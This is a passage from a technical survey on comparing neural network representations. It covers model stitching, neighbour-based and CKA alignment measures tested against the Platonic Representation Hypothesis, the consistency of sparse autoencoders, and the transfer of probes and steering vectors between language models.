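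With the donor's activation alone, the best predictor in V has loss L_joined. With both activations, a predictor in V can use either one, so the best loss is the smaller of L_joined and L_own. The receiver's activation therefore adds L_joined − L_own when the joined network has the higher loss, and nothing otherwise. For example, if the receiver has a loss of 0.30 bits and the best joined network has a loss of 0.45, the receiver's activation adds 0.15 bits. If the joined network's loss is 0.20 bits instead, the receiver's activation adds nothing.

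The family V contains no predictor that combines the two activations. If the donor recognises half the classes and the receiver the other half, a predictor that used both activations might do much better than one that used either alone, but this measure would not show this gain. The result also depends on the receiver's later layers, which may not use all the information the donor supplies.

A zero gap shows only that the donor's activations contain at least as much usable information about the label as the receiver's. They may contain more, as when a donor trained on more data improved a weaker receiver. Bansal and colleagues also found that wide networks could improve narrow ones, "but not vice versa". Within a single network, the skipped layers turn an early activation into a later one, so a sufficiently flexible map can always do the same. Mapping a later activation back to an earlier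 one may be impossible, because layers discard information.

Almudévar and Ortega therefore test both directions. For each, they divide the joined network's accuracy by the receiving network's own accuracy, and they use the lower ratio as the similarity score. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image models, the difference between directions was most often close to zero, but it was large for many pairs.

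Testing both directions would not have shown that the colour-patch network differs from the digit network. On the coloured digits, their two ratios are 0.999/0.978 = 1.02 and 0.985/0.686 = 1.44, so the pair would count as fully similar. Those figures come from an early join, where both donors probably still passed on colour and shape, but the problem would remain if each passed on only one. When colour and digit always go together, a network that keeps only colour has the same information about the label as one that keeps only shape.

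A more detailed task can distinguish layers that look similar on a coarser one. Almudévar and Ortega prove that similarity on a fine-grained task guarantees similarity on any coarser task derived from it, provided the family of predictors allows the conversion, but the reverse doesn't hold. In their tests on CIFAR-100, which groups 100 classes of photographs into 20 broader ones, layers were more similar on the broad classes, with a few exceptions that the researchers attribute to training noise. The most demanding task is to reconstruct the input.

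For the coloured digits, a finer task would be to identify both colour and digit in images where the two vary independently. A network that kept only colour would then leave 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the digit. But researchers have to know which cues to separate before they can design the task. Reconstructing the input avoids that choice, but it also penalises differences in details that neither network uses. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that deep linear networks can generalise well without their internal representations matching the task, so networks that behave alike may well differ in such details.

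### Matching activations directly

Another remedy is direct matching, which fits the map to reproduce the receiver's own activation for the same input, without using the labels. The activation-matching loss in distillation has the same aim. Researchers can find a good map by solving a set of linear equations, without the repeated training steps that label-based stitching requires. In *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity compared the two methods on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10.

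Their main check was that every layer in a network should be more similar to itself than to any other layer, and that between two networks of the same design, each layer should be most similar to the one in the same position. The table shows how often each method picked the expected layer, with similarity measured by the joined network's accuracy.

| Expected match | Guessing | Map trained on labels | Direct matching |
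|---|---|---|---|
| Same layer, same ResNet | 12.5% | 63.75% | 100% |
| Same layer, same transformer | 8.3% | 24.17% | 100% |
| Same position, other ResNet | 12.5% | 35.28% | 66.39% |
| Same position, other transformer | 8.3% | 10.00% | 11.85% |

With label-based maps, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity fed the output of the last block of an eight-block ResNet back in after the first block, and the network kept essentially all its accuracy. When they instead fed the first block's output in after the last block, the joined network kept only 40%.

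To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise unusual activations at each layer. When the last block fed the layer after the first, the detector separated the mapped activations from normal ones perfectly (AUROC 1.00), although the joined network's accuracy had not dropped. The map was producing activations that the receiver never produces itself but that still lead to the right label. Every label-based map had started from the direct-matching solution, so training on labels had moved the maps away from normal activations. This supports Hernandez and colleagues' suspicion.

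For transformers, direct matching identified the corresponding layer in another network barely more often than guessing would. It did better when Balogh and Jelasity scored matches by the distance between activations instead of by accuracy, identifying the corresponding layer 92.50% of the time for ResNets and 25.19% for transformers. CKA, a widely used similarity score that needs no map, did slightly better than that.

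The method can also be too strict, because it counts errors in parts of the activation that the receiver ignores. Lenc and Vedaldi had already run into this problem when they trained maps to undo a vertical flip of the image. From the third layer on, maps that reproduced activations more closely gave worse classifications than maps trained on labels.

Balogh and Jelasity still consider label-based stitching a good way to show that two layers are not similar. If such a flexible map fails, the layers are probably incompatible. As with probes, however, the map may fail because its training went wrong. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, lists random variation in training as a source of unstable results.

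Direct matching also cannot reliably detect when two networks use different cues. If each digit always appears in its own colour, the donor's ten colour clusters correspond one to one with the receiver's ten digit clusters. A map can then approximate the receiver's activations without any information about shape.

### Inputs the donor cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, change the images used to train the map. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels for 200 steps, until the donor's activation at the join is almost the same as for x. The resulting image x′ may look nothing like x. They then train the map to reproduce the receiver's response to x′ and test it on ordinary images.

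Suppose the donor responds only to colour, the receiver responds only to shape, and x is a 7 on a blue background. The synthetic image will be blue but may not contain a 7, so the receiver will respond to whatever shapes are there. The map learns to connect "blue" with that response. A real blue 7 later produces the same activation in the donor, so the joined network gives the wrong answer. If the receiver also relied on colour, it would respond to both images in the same way and the map would work.

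The method requires a map that learns from the receiver. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained such maps by direct matching, by matching the receiver's output probabilities, and with a new loss that matches the receiver's activations at the join and at several later layers. Maps trained only on the correct labels do not benefit, because the synthetic image has the same label as the original and produces the same response in the donor.

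In the main test, the receiver was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. One donor had been trained on copies of the same photographs with added coloured pixels that revealed the class, and it did only slightly better than chance on normal photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues measured how closely the joined network's probabilities agreed with the receiver's on each image, with identical predictions scoring 100%. With ordinary training images that included the coloured pixels, every loss, even direct matching, gave high agreement at the deeper layers. With the synthetic images, agreement quickly fell to chance for all the losses that learn from the receiver.

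Training the map on synthetic images also helped when neither network had seen the coloured pixels before. The donor in this test had trained on ten ImageNet categories. Ordinary stitching still exploited the pixels, so the map itself must have learned to use them. The researchers measured this by comparing agreement on the usual test images with agreement after swapping the pixel patterns between classes. The difference was often close to zero when they trained the map on synthetic images.

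Athanasiadis and colleagues also revisited a comparison between robust and non-robust networks. A robust network is trained on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. Here the changes were at most 8/255 (about 3%) of the brightness range, and half of the training examples were adversarial. Balogh and Jelasity's *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* (2023) had studied such pairs with label-based stitching, and Athanasiadis and colleagues cite it as showing that the two kinds of network are functionally similar.

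Ordinary stitching, with either direct matching or the new loss, gave the same impression for both normal and adversarial images. Training on synthetic images revealed differences that ordinary stitching had missed. With these images, pairs of robust networks agreed more than any other combination, including two non-robust networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. This fits earlier findings, which Athanasiadis and colleagues cite, that non-robust networks tend to differ in what they ignore and that adversarial training reduces these differences.

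The extra sensitivity takes a lot of computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 200 steps for each comes to 10 million image updates for one donor at one layer, and Athanasiadis and colleagues joined their ResNets at nine layers. They also had to drop the random crops and flips that normally add variety to training, because the donor might distinguish an altered synthetic image from the original. Repeating the ordinary experiments without crops and flips made little difference, so their absence does not explain the results.

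No loss was best for every design. Matching output probabilities gave the highest agreement in transformers but made shortcuts easier. In one larger transformer, training with this loss failed to find the trivial map that joins a network to itself. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that they have no independent measure of similarity to check theirs against.

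Agreement on the synthetic images might also drop because the receiver relies on different cues from the donor, or because the images are unlike anything it has seen. Agreement fell somewhat even between two networks trained the same way on the same photographs. The sharper fall for the donor that relied on coloured pixels is good evidence that the method detects a difference in cues, but a moderate drop between two ordinary networks is harder to interpret.

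## Features that recur across separately trained models

Stitching compares two networks through a trained map, which can create a match of its own. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the same inputs through both networks and comparing the activations directly. They often do so to test universality, a word that in practice covers three claims, which need separate evidence:

1. The models have a similar overall geometry, so inputs that are far apart in one are also far apart in the other.
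2. Each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models.
3. Individual features match, so a feature in one model has a counterpart in the other that is active on the same inputs.

### A measure for each claim

Suppose two models each represent six film reviews by a single number:

| Review | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Romance 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Romance 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Horror 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Horror 2 | 11 | 21 |
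| Documentary 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Documentary 2 | 21 | 11 |

Both models keep each genre together but put the genres in a different order.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures overall geometry. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per input, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when pairs of inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. It reaches 1 when the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a change of overall scale. With one number per input, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. The correlation in the table is 0.50, so CKA is 0.25.

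Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) is the share of an input's *k* nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, averaged over all inputs. In both models here, every review's nearest neighbour is the other review of its genre, so with *k* = 1 the score is 1. Two unrelated models would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average for *n* inputs, which is 0.2 in this example. Identical geometry always gives a score of 1, but these two models also score 1 with different geometries.

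To compare individual features, researchers can train an SAE on each model and then match features between the SAEs. Suppose one SAE has a feature with values of 2 and 3 on the horror reviews and 0 on the rest. The other SAE has a feature with values of 4 and 6 on the horror reviews and 0 on the rest, and another with a value of 2 on every horror review and documentary review. Their correlations with the first SAE's feature are 1.00 and 0.49, so the horror feature is the match. Repeating this for every feature gives a distribution of correlations, which researchers can summarise by its median.

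### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data and tasks are converging to a "shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and better models recover more of the world that produced both.

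Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models by mKNN on photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of other visual tasks had similar neighbours, while weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the nearest pictures in the vision model and the captions nearest to its caption in the language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Language models that matched a vision model more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

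One proposed cause of convergence is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Another is that large models are more likely than small ones to reach the best solution, if there is one. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that models trained on different senses may never fully converge, because touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour. They also cited the stitching results of Lenc and Vedaldi and of Bansal and colleagues, but the later experiments with colour patches made those results much less persuasive.

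### Scores that rise by chance

Large models can also score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*: the width of the activations and the number of layers.

Width matters because random vectors with many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another. Each input is then similar only to itself in both models, so CKA can be high even if the models are unrelated. For independent random activations of width *d* on *n* inputs, CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). In the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues repeated, *d*/*n* ranged from 0.19 to 8, which would give chance scores from 0.16 to 0.89. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the actual inflation is smaller. For mKNN, the chance score depends on *k* and *n* but not on width, and is about 1% with 10 neighbours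 and 1,024 inputs.

Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A pair of models with 24 and 32 layers gives 768 chances to find a high score. Deeper models provide more chances, and they also tend to be wider.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects with a permutation test:

1. Compute the score for the correctly paired pictures and captions, including the search for the best pair of layers.
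2. Shuffle the captions, using the same order at every layer, and compute the score again in the same way.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

For example, a wide model with a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30 gets a calibrated score of 0.14. A narrow model with a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.18 gets 0.15, which is almost the same despite its lower raw score.

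Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive to small distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models shared neighbours without sharing the distances to them. Video models gave the same overall pattern. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near which others.

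### Structure and distance

The calibrated results seem to separate local from global similarity. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the measures also differ in another way. mKNN uses only which inputs are neighbours, while CKA depends on how similar each pair of inputs is. CKA might therefore have lost its trend because it takes distances into account rather than because it is global.

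To test this, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores distances. They found each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of *n* − 1 links that connects all *n* inputs with the smallest total length, and counted the links that each pair of models shared. All 204 pairs scored above chance. Ranking the pairs by this score gave almost the same order as ranking them by mKNN, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

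You and colleagues then reduced the weight of any shared link whose length differed between the models. Under a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to 0.39, the neighbour score kept 39.2% of its original value and the tree score kept 34.9%. Under a setting ten times as strict, they kept 5.8% and 5.5%. These drops are not surprising, because a stricter requirement lowers any such score. The tendency of larger models to score higher also weakened on both measures, which is more informative. They concluded that models converge on structure at both scales but much less on distances.

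The spanning tree may be more local than it seems. In the six-review example, the two trees share three of their five links, and all three join reviews of the same genre. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats mKNN with *k* = 1. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish a trend with model size.

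Shi and colleagues also question whether Gröger and colleagues' calibration removed only a false trend from CKA. When CKA is maximized over layers, the score expected by chance rises with the number of directions in which the activations vary, so calibration subtracts more from some models than from others. For the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from each model's activations separately, with no information about how the models were related. When they calibrated CKA at a fixed middle or final layer, the trend kept its original direction. Whether models converge in overall geometry is therefore an open question.

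Even the neighbour result depends on the test set. In a 2026 experiment by Koepke and colleagues, discussed by Shi and colleagues, mKNN collapsed as the number of inputs grew and *k* stayed the same. The ten photographs nearest to a picture of a dog might show other dogs when chosen from a thousand, but dogs of the same breed in the same pose when chosen from a million, and captions seldom specify those details. In several of Shi and colleagues' tests, the score was nearly stable when *k* grew in proportion to the number of inputs. This suggests that pictures and captions share broad groupings more reliably than fine ones. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise argues that the models alone probably don't fully explain alignment, because activations also depend on the inputs chosen for the comparison.

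### Two dictionaries for one model

Matching neighbours give little information about individual features, which researchers usually find with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAEs that differ only in their random starting parameters find the same features. They trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with the same text in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 features.

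An SAE has two vectors for each feature, one that detects it and one that adds it to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs every feature with a unique counterpart in the other SAE, so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once for each kind of vector. A feature counted as shared if both runs gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

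The SAEs trained on Pythia shared only 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs on Pythia reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

The language model was the same each time, so its geometry and neighbours were identical, and the disagreement must have come from the SAEs. Disagreement between SAEs trained on different models is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

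Features found in only one SAE can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for identifying the passages where it was active. The other SAE's closest feature was unrelated. Features found in more SAEs had better descriptions on average, but many found in only one were also easy to interpret. A single SAE therefore misses features that a researcher would want to know about. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing all of a model's features to establish that it will never lie, and these missing features are a problem for that approach.

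The amount of disagreement depends on how researchers train the SAEs. Larger dictionaries had less in common, and longer training increased the overlap. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active, were less consistent than an older design that penalises total activity. Earlier experiments with the older design and smaller dictionaries had found that SAEs shared over 90% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

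### One dictionary for four models

Training a single dictionary on several models at once avoids the matching problem. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this with four language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers found places where all four had read the same passage and took each model's activation there. Each model has its own encoder, which converts an activation into values for 32,768 shared features, and its own decoder, which converts them back. Only 128 features are active at a time.

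Half of the time during training, the system chose these 128 features by rescaling the four models' feature values to the same overall size, adding them up and taking the highest totals. The other half of the time, one randomly chosen model determined the features for all four. Training also required each model's feature values to reconstruct the activations of the other three.

When each model selected its own features, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations on average. Separate SAEs explained 83.1%, so sharing the dictionary preserved 96.6% of their performance.

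Ognev and colleagues tested whether a feature behaves the same way in different models by correlating its values across a large sample of text. The result depends heavily on whether the active features are selected jointly for all the models or separately for each. Suppose joint selection makes a feature active on the same three tokens out of 100 in two models, with values of 2, 3 and 4 in the first model and 4, 2 and 3 in the second. The correlation is −0.50 on those three tokens but 0.89 over all 100, because the feature is zero on the other 97 in both models. Joint selection put those zeros in the same places, so the high correlation is partly a product of the method. With separate selection, a feature can be active in one model and inactive in the other, which lowers the correlation.

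The table gives the median correlation per feature. SPARC is an earlier method for training a shared dictionary.

| Dictionary | Joint selection | Each model alone |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| Separate SAEs for different models, matched afterwards | – | 0.428 |
| Two SAEs for the same Qwen3 model, matched afterwards | – | 0.770 |

SharedSAE's correlation is 1.8 times that of the matched separate SAEs and about as high as that of two SAEs trained on one model, although the second comparison uses a single pair of SAEs and a smaller sample of text. SPARC looked best under joint selection and worst without it, when its median correlation was zero. That median overstates the failure because it includes many features that are rarely active. On a core of about 7,600 frequently used features, SPARC's correlations were around 0.75.

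Selecting features separately does not remove all the agreement that training created, because the encoders had already learned to select features that worked for the other models and to give them values that reconstructed the other models' activations. In a smaller experiment, dropping the reconstruction requirement lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. The result shows that one dictionary can describe all four models well, but not that researchers would find the same features if they studied each model independently.

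Ognev and colleagues also added models after training. In one test, they trained the dictionary on three models, froze it, and trained only an encoder and a decoder for the fourth. On average, the new model's reconstructions were 97.9% as good as those of its own SAE. Its features correlated with those of the original three at 0.785, the same as in joint training.

The shared features mostly had the same meaning in every model, but the models may use them differently. For 90 features, Ognev and colleagues obtained a separate label from each model's strongest examples, and all four labels named the same concept for 88 of the features. Scores for how strongly a feature affects a model's output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Adding a geology feature's direction to the activations pushed all four models towards that topic, and doing the same with a religion feature worked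 in three. But features that detect a particular kind of token, such as the name of a month, never made any model produce more of those tokens.

### From recurrence to meaning

Models with similar training data can learn the same mistake from it, so finding a feature in many of them doesn't establish that it corresponds to something real. For example, many classifiers trained on the IMDb reviews could share a direction that tracks genre but appears to track opinion. Recurrence would be good evidence if the models made independent errors, since many models would be unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

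Ognev and colleagues tried to rule out an effect of shared text by testing their dictionary on Wikipedia, which they had not used to train it. The median correlation was 0.72, only slightly lower than before. The result therefore does not depend on the text used to train the dictionary, but it could still depend on the text used to train the four language models, because the test used the same models. To find out, researchers would have to train models on collections with different artefacts, such as one where the horror reviews are mostly positive.

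Agreement between vision and language models is harder to attribute to a shared file or a formatting quirk, but both can still learn the same correlation. Photographs often show cows on grass, and the word "cow" often appears near "grass" in text, so both kinds of model might represent cows as close to meadows. The correlation is real, but a feature that tracks it could easily be mistaken for one that identifies cows. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a state that responds to both cows and meadows could mean either "cow" or "cow or meadow". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity measures behind the Platonic hypothesis cannot settle such cases, so using them risks mistaking a spurious correlation for genuine representation.

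Models can also agree because their designs are similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random parameters, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their design and from receiving the same inputs.

A feature that appears in only one model can matter too. If fine-tuning gave one model a hidden behavior, for example, the feature behind it would probably be missing from the others. SharedSAE contained very few such features. When Ognev and colleagues examined 66 candidates without limiting how many features could be active, 41 also responded in other models, and only 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, were clearly confined to one. But a method that rewards features for working in all four models will tend to leave out those that don't, and the variance that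 SharedSAE fails to explain may include some of them. Other researchers train shared dictionaries specifically to find differences, such as those between a model and its fine-tuned version.

A feature can also recur across models without being useful in a transfer test, because a feature that every model already computes adds little for any receiver. A rarer feature may help much more if the receiver has some way to use it.

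## Moving probes and steering directions between language models

Researchers have to train a shared dictionary on every model it covers. Often they have just one direction from one model, such as a sentiment probe or a steering direction, and want to use it in another model without labelling new examples. To do that, they have to translate it from the first model's coordinates into the second's.

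### Copying a direction unchanged

Probes and steering vectors can't simply be copied between most pairs of models, because the models' internal coordinates differ. Copying can work between models trained from the same starting parameters. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's answers to maths problems. They trained one vector per layer without changing the model's own parameters. They then added the vectors, unchanged, to sibling models of the same width and depth, and measured each sibling's improvement as a share of the gain from vectors trained on that sibling.

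Vectors from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, gave the instruction-tuned version 0.94 of that gain in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.55 in Qwen2.5-7B. Moving vectors from the instruction-tuned version to the base model gave only 0.28 to 0.38. Vectors from the maths version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-tuned version worse, with a score of −0.34. Fine-tuning seems to leave many directions roughly unchanged, but not reliably.

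### Two rules

For other pairs of models, researchers run the same text through both, record the activations at one layer in each, and fit an affine map by regression. They fit another map for the way back:

**h**_R ≈ M**h**_D + **b**

**h**_D ≈ N**h**_R + **c**

Here **h**_D and **h**_R are the donor's and receiver's activations. The text is neutral (for example, Wikipedia sentences) and has no labels for the concept that researchers want to transfer. The map therefore can't learn the concept from labels, unlike a stitching map trained on them.

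A steering direction is a change in an activation. If the donor's activation moves from **h** to **h** + **δ**, the mapped activation moves by

M(**h** + **δ**) + **b** − (M**h** + **b**) = M**δ**

The offset **b** cancels, so a steering direction moves forward by M.

To use the donor's probe **w** on the receiver, one maps the receiver's activation back to the donor and applies the probe there:

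**w**·**h**_D ≈ **w**·(N**h**_R + **c**) = (Nᵀ**w**)·**h**_R + **w**·**c**

The last term is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking of scores. A probe therefore moves by Nᵀ, the transpose of the reverse map.

Steering directions and probes have to be rescaled in opposite ways when they are moved between models. If an activation value is twice as large in the receiving model, a steering direction's component along it has to double to have the same effect, but a probe's weight on it has to halve to give the same output. Similarly, switching from kilograms to grams multiplies a quantity by 1,000 and divides the price per unit by 1,000.

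Suppose each model's activations have two numbers, the map from donor to receiver is M = diag(2, 0.5), and there is no offset. The receiver's first number is twice the donor's and its second is half the donor's, so the reverse map is N = diag(0.5, 2). The donor's probe is (1, 1). Adding the displacement (1, −1) to a donor activation doesn't change the probe's output, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

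| | Donor | Receiver, correct rules | Receiver, probe moved forward by M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | (1, 1) | (0.5, 2) | (2, 0.5) |
| Displacement | (1, −1) | (2, −0.5) | (2, −0.5) |
| Change in the probe's score | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |

With the correct rules, the displacement still doesn't change the probe's score. If a researcher instead transfers the probe as though it were a steering direction, the same displacement raises the score by 2 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.75.

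In general, (Nᵀ**w**)·(M**δ**) = **w**·(NM**δ**), which equals the original score **w**·**δ** whenever N undoes M. Maps fitted to real models undo each other only approximately. If M is a rotation and N undoes it, the two rules give the same vector, because the transpose of a rotation is also its inverse.

### Small and large models from one family

Chen and colleagues used these rules to connect pairs of models from the same family. They fitted the maps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and added a penalty that pushed the two maps closer to being inverses of each other. To check the maps, they stitched each pair together in both directions and had the joined networks predict the next token. The table gives the average prediction loss in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) and its increase over the loss of the model that supplies the later layers.

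| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9%) |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8%) |

Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the maps preserve most of the information the later layers use. But no joined network did better than the smaller of its two models, and only the one that fed GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium came close. Mapping the smaller model's activations into the larger model's space and back raised its loss by less than 1%. Mapping the larger model's activations into the smaller space and back raised its loss by between 1.4% and 13%, presumably because the smaller space can't represent everything in the larger one.

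A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs both rules, because the vectors that detect features move like probes and those that write them move like steering directions. Chen and colleagues found that transferred SAEs were better than random ones but much worse than ones trained on the target model. Moving an SAE from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium raised the share of variance left unexplained from 11% to 39%. The share rose from 21% to 42% in Gemma and from 17% to 52% in Pythia. One cause is that the transferred features span only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. Still, training an SAE for Pythia 160M from the transferred features took 30% to 50% less computation to reach a high explained variance than starting from scratch, if the smaller model's SAE was already available.

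Probes transferred better. Across eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia 70M's full activations was, without retraining, about as accurate on Pythia 160M as a probe trained on that model. Probes that used only a few SAE features beat random features on most tasks but did poorly on the code and language tasks. Retraining these probes on the same transferred features fixed this, so the features still carried the information and only the probes' weights were wrong.

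### Steering towards another language

Chen and colleagues computed a steering direction for each language as the difference between average activations on English text and on its translation into that language. They added the direction while a Gemma-2 model answered English prompts that did not ask for another language, and counted how many answers were in the target language. Without steering, at most 1% of answers were in the target language. The table compares each model's own directions with transferred ones for six of the 20 languages.

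| Language | 2B, own | 2B, from 9B | 9B, own | 9B, from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |

German and Spanish transferred almost completely and Czech hardly at all. Languages that appear more often in OpenWebText tended to transfer better. The two models may represent rare languages differently, or the map may handle them poorly because it was fitted on OpenWebText, which contains little Czech. Fitting a new map on multilingual text would help distinguish these explanations.

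The borrowed direction's large advantage over the model's own in the French row is probably misleading. The 9B model's own directions scored 9% or less for nine languages, which are consecutive when sorted by language code, from French to Romanian. Nothing about the languages explains that pattern, so the cause is more likely a fault in the run.

Chen and colleagues had weaker results when they steered instruction-tuned Gemma models to follow formatting instructions. They took the steering directions from the last token of a chat prompt, close to special markers that separate the speakers' turns. These markers don't occur in OpenWebText, so Chen and colleagues suspect that the map never learned to translate activations near them. The directions were also noisy because they came from a small number of examples.

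### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe and a steering direction may differ even inside one model. Suppose the first number in an activation is a review's opinion plus a disturbance from the review's length, and the second number is the disturbance alone:

h₁ = y + n,  h₂ = n

Here y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and n has the same distribution in both groups. The average positive activation minus the average negative one is (1, 0). The best probe is (1, −1), because h₁ − h₂ = y exactly. It uses the second number only to cancel the noise in the first. Adding (1, 0) to an activation would change only the opinion, while adding (1, −1) would also change the record of the review's length.

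A standard formula covers both directions and those in between:

**w**_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ **Δμ**

Δμ is the difference between the two averages, and Σ is the covariance within each group, which measures how the numbers vary together for reasons other than the concept. If n has variance s², the formula gives a direction proportional to (s² + λ, −s²). A λ near zero gives the probe (1, −1), λ = s² gives (2, −1), and a very large λ gives the mean difference (1, 0).

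Which direction steers best depends on how the later layers use the two numbers, so it has to be measured. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this for 14 directions from the family in each of three instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They tested two concepts, truthfulness on TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions) and sentiment in Yelp reviews.

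They scored probing by AUROC. For truthfulness, they scored steering by how much it raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the shift towards positive words. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so they compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

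The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and their λ was close to the average variance within groups in all six combinations of model and concept. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths, and in 59 of 60 cases the best region for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best region for probing. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all.

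For truthfulness, directions near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. Their angle to the mean difference explains much of this. In Llama, the cosine between them was low, and the limit on side effects allowed only a slightly harder push along the probe. A simple model in which only the part of the push along the mean difference affects the answers predicted 38% of the mean difference's effect, compared with a measured 21%. The gap between probing and steering was largest in Gemma, where the mean difference was close to guessing as a probe for truthfulness (AUROC 0.596) but still changed the answers when added.

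The sentiment results are less clear. The best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, and some intermediate directions steered 27% to 56% better. Sadeghi and Becker had taken those directions from up to 120 words of a review but steered on prompts of 24 words plus the closing phrase. With the same text for both, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, but the gap between the best probing and steering directions remained.

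### Transfer between three families

Sadeghi and Becker then transferred both kinds of direction between the three models, which come from different developers and split text into tokens differently. They fitted the maps on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text, matching the activations at the end of each piece.

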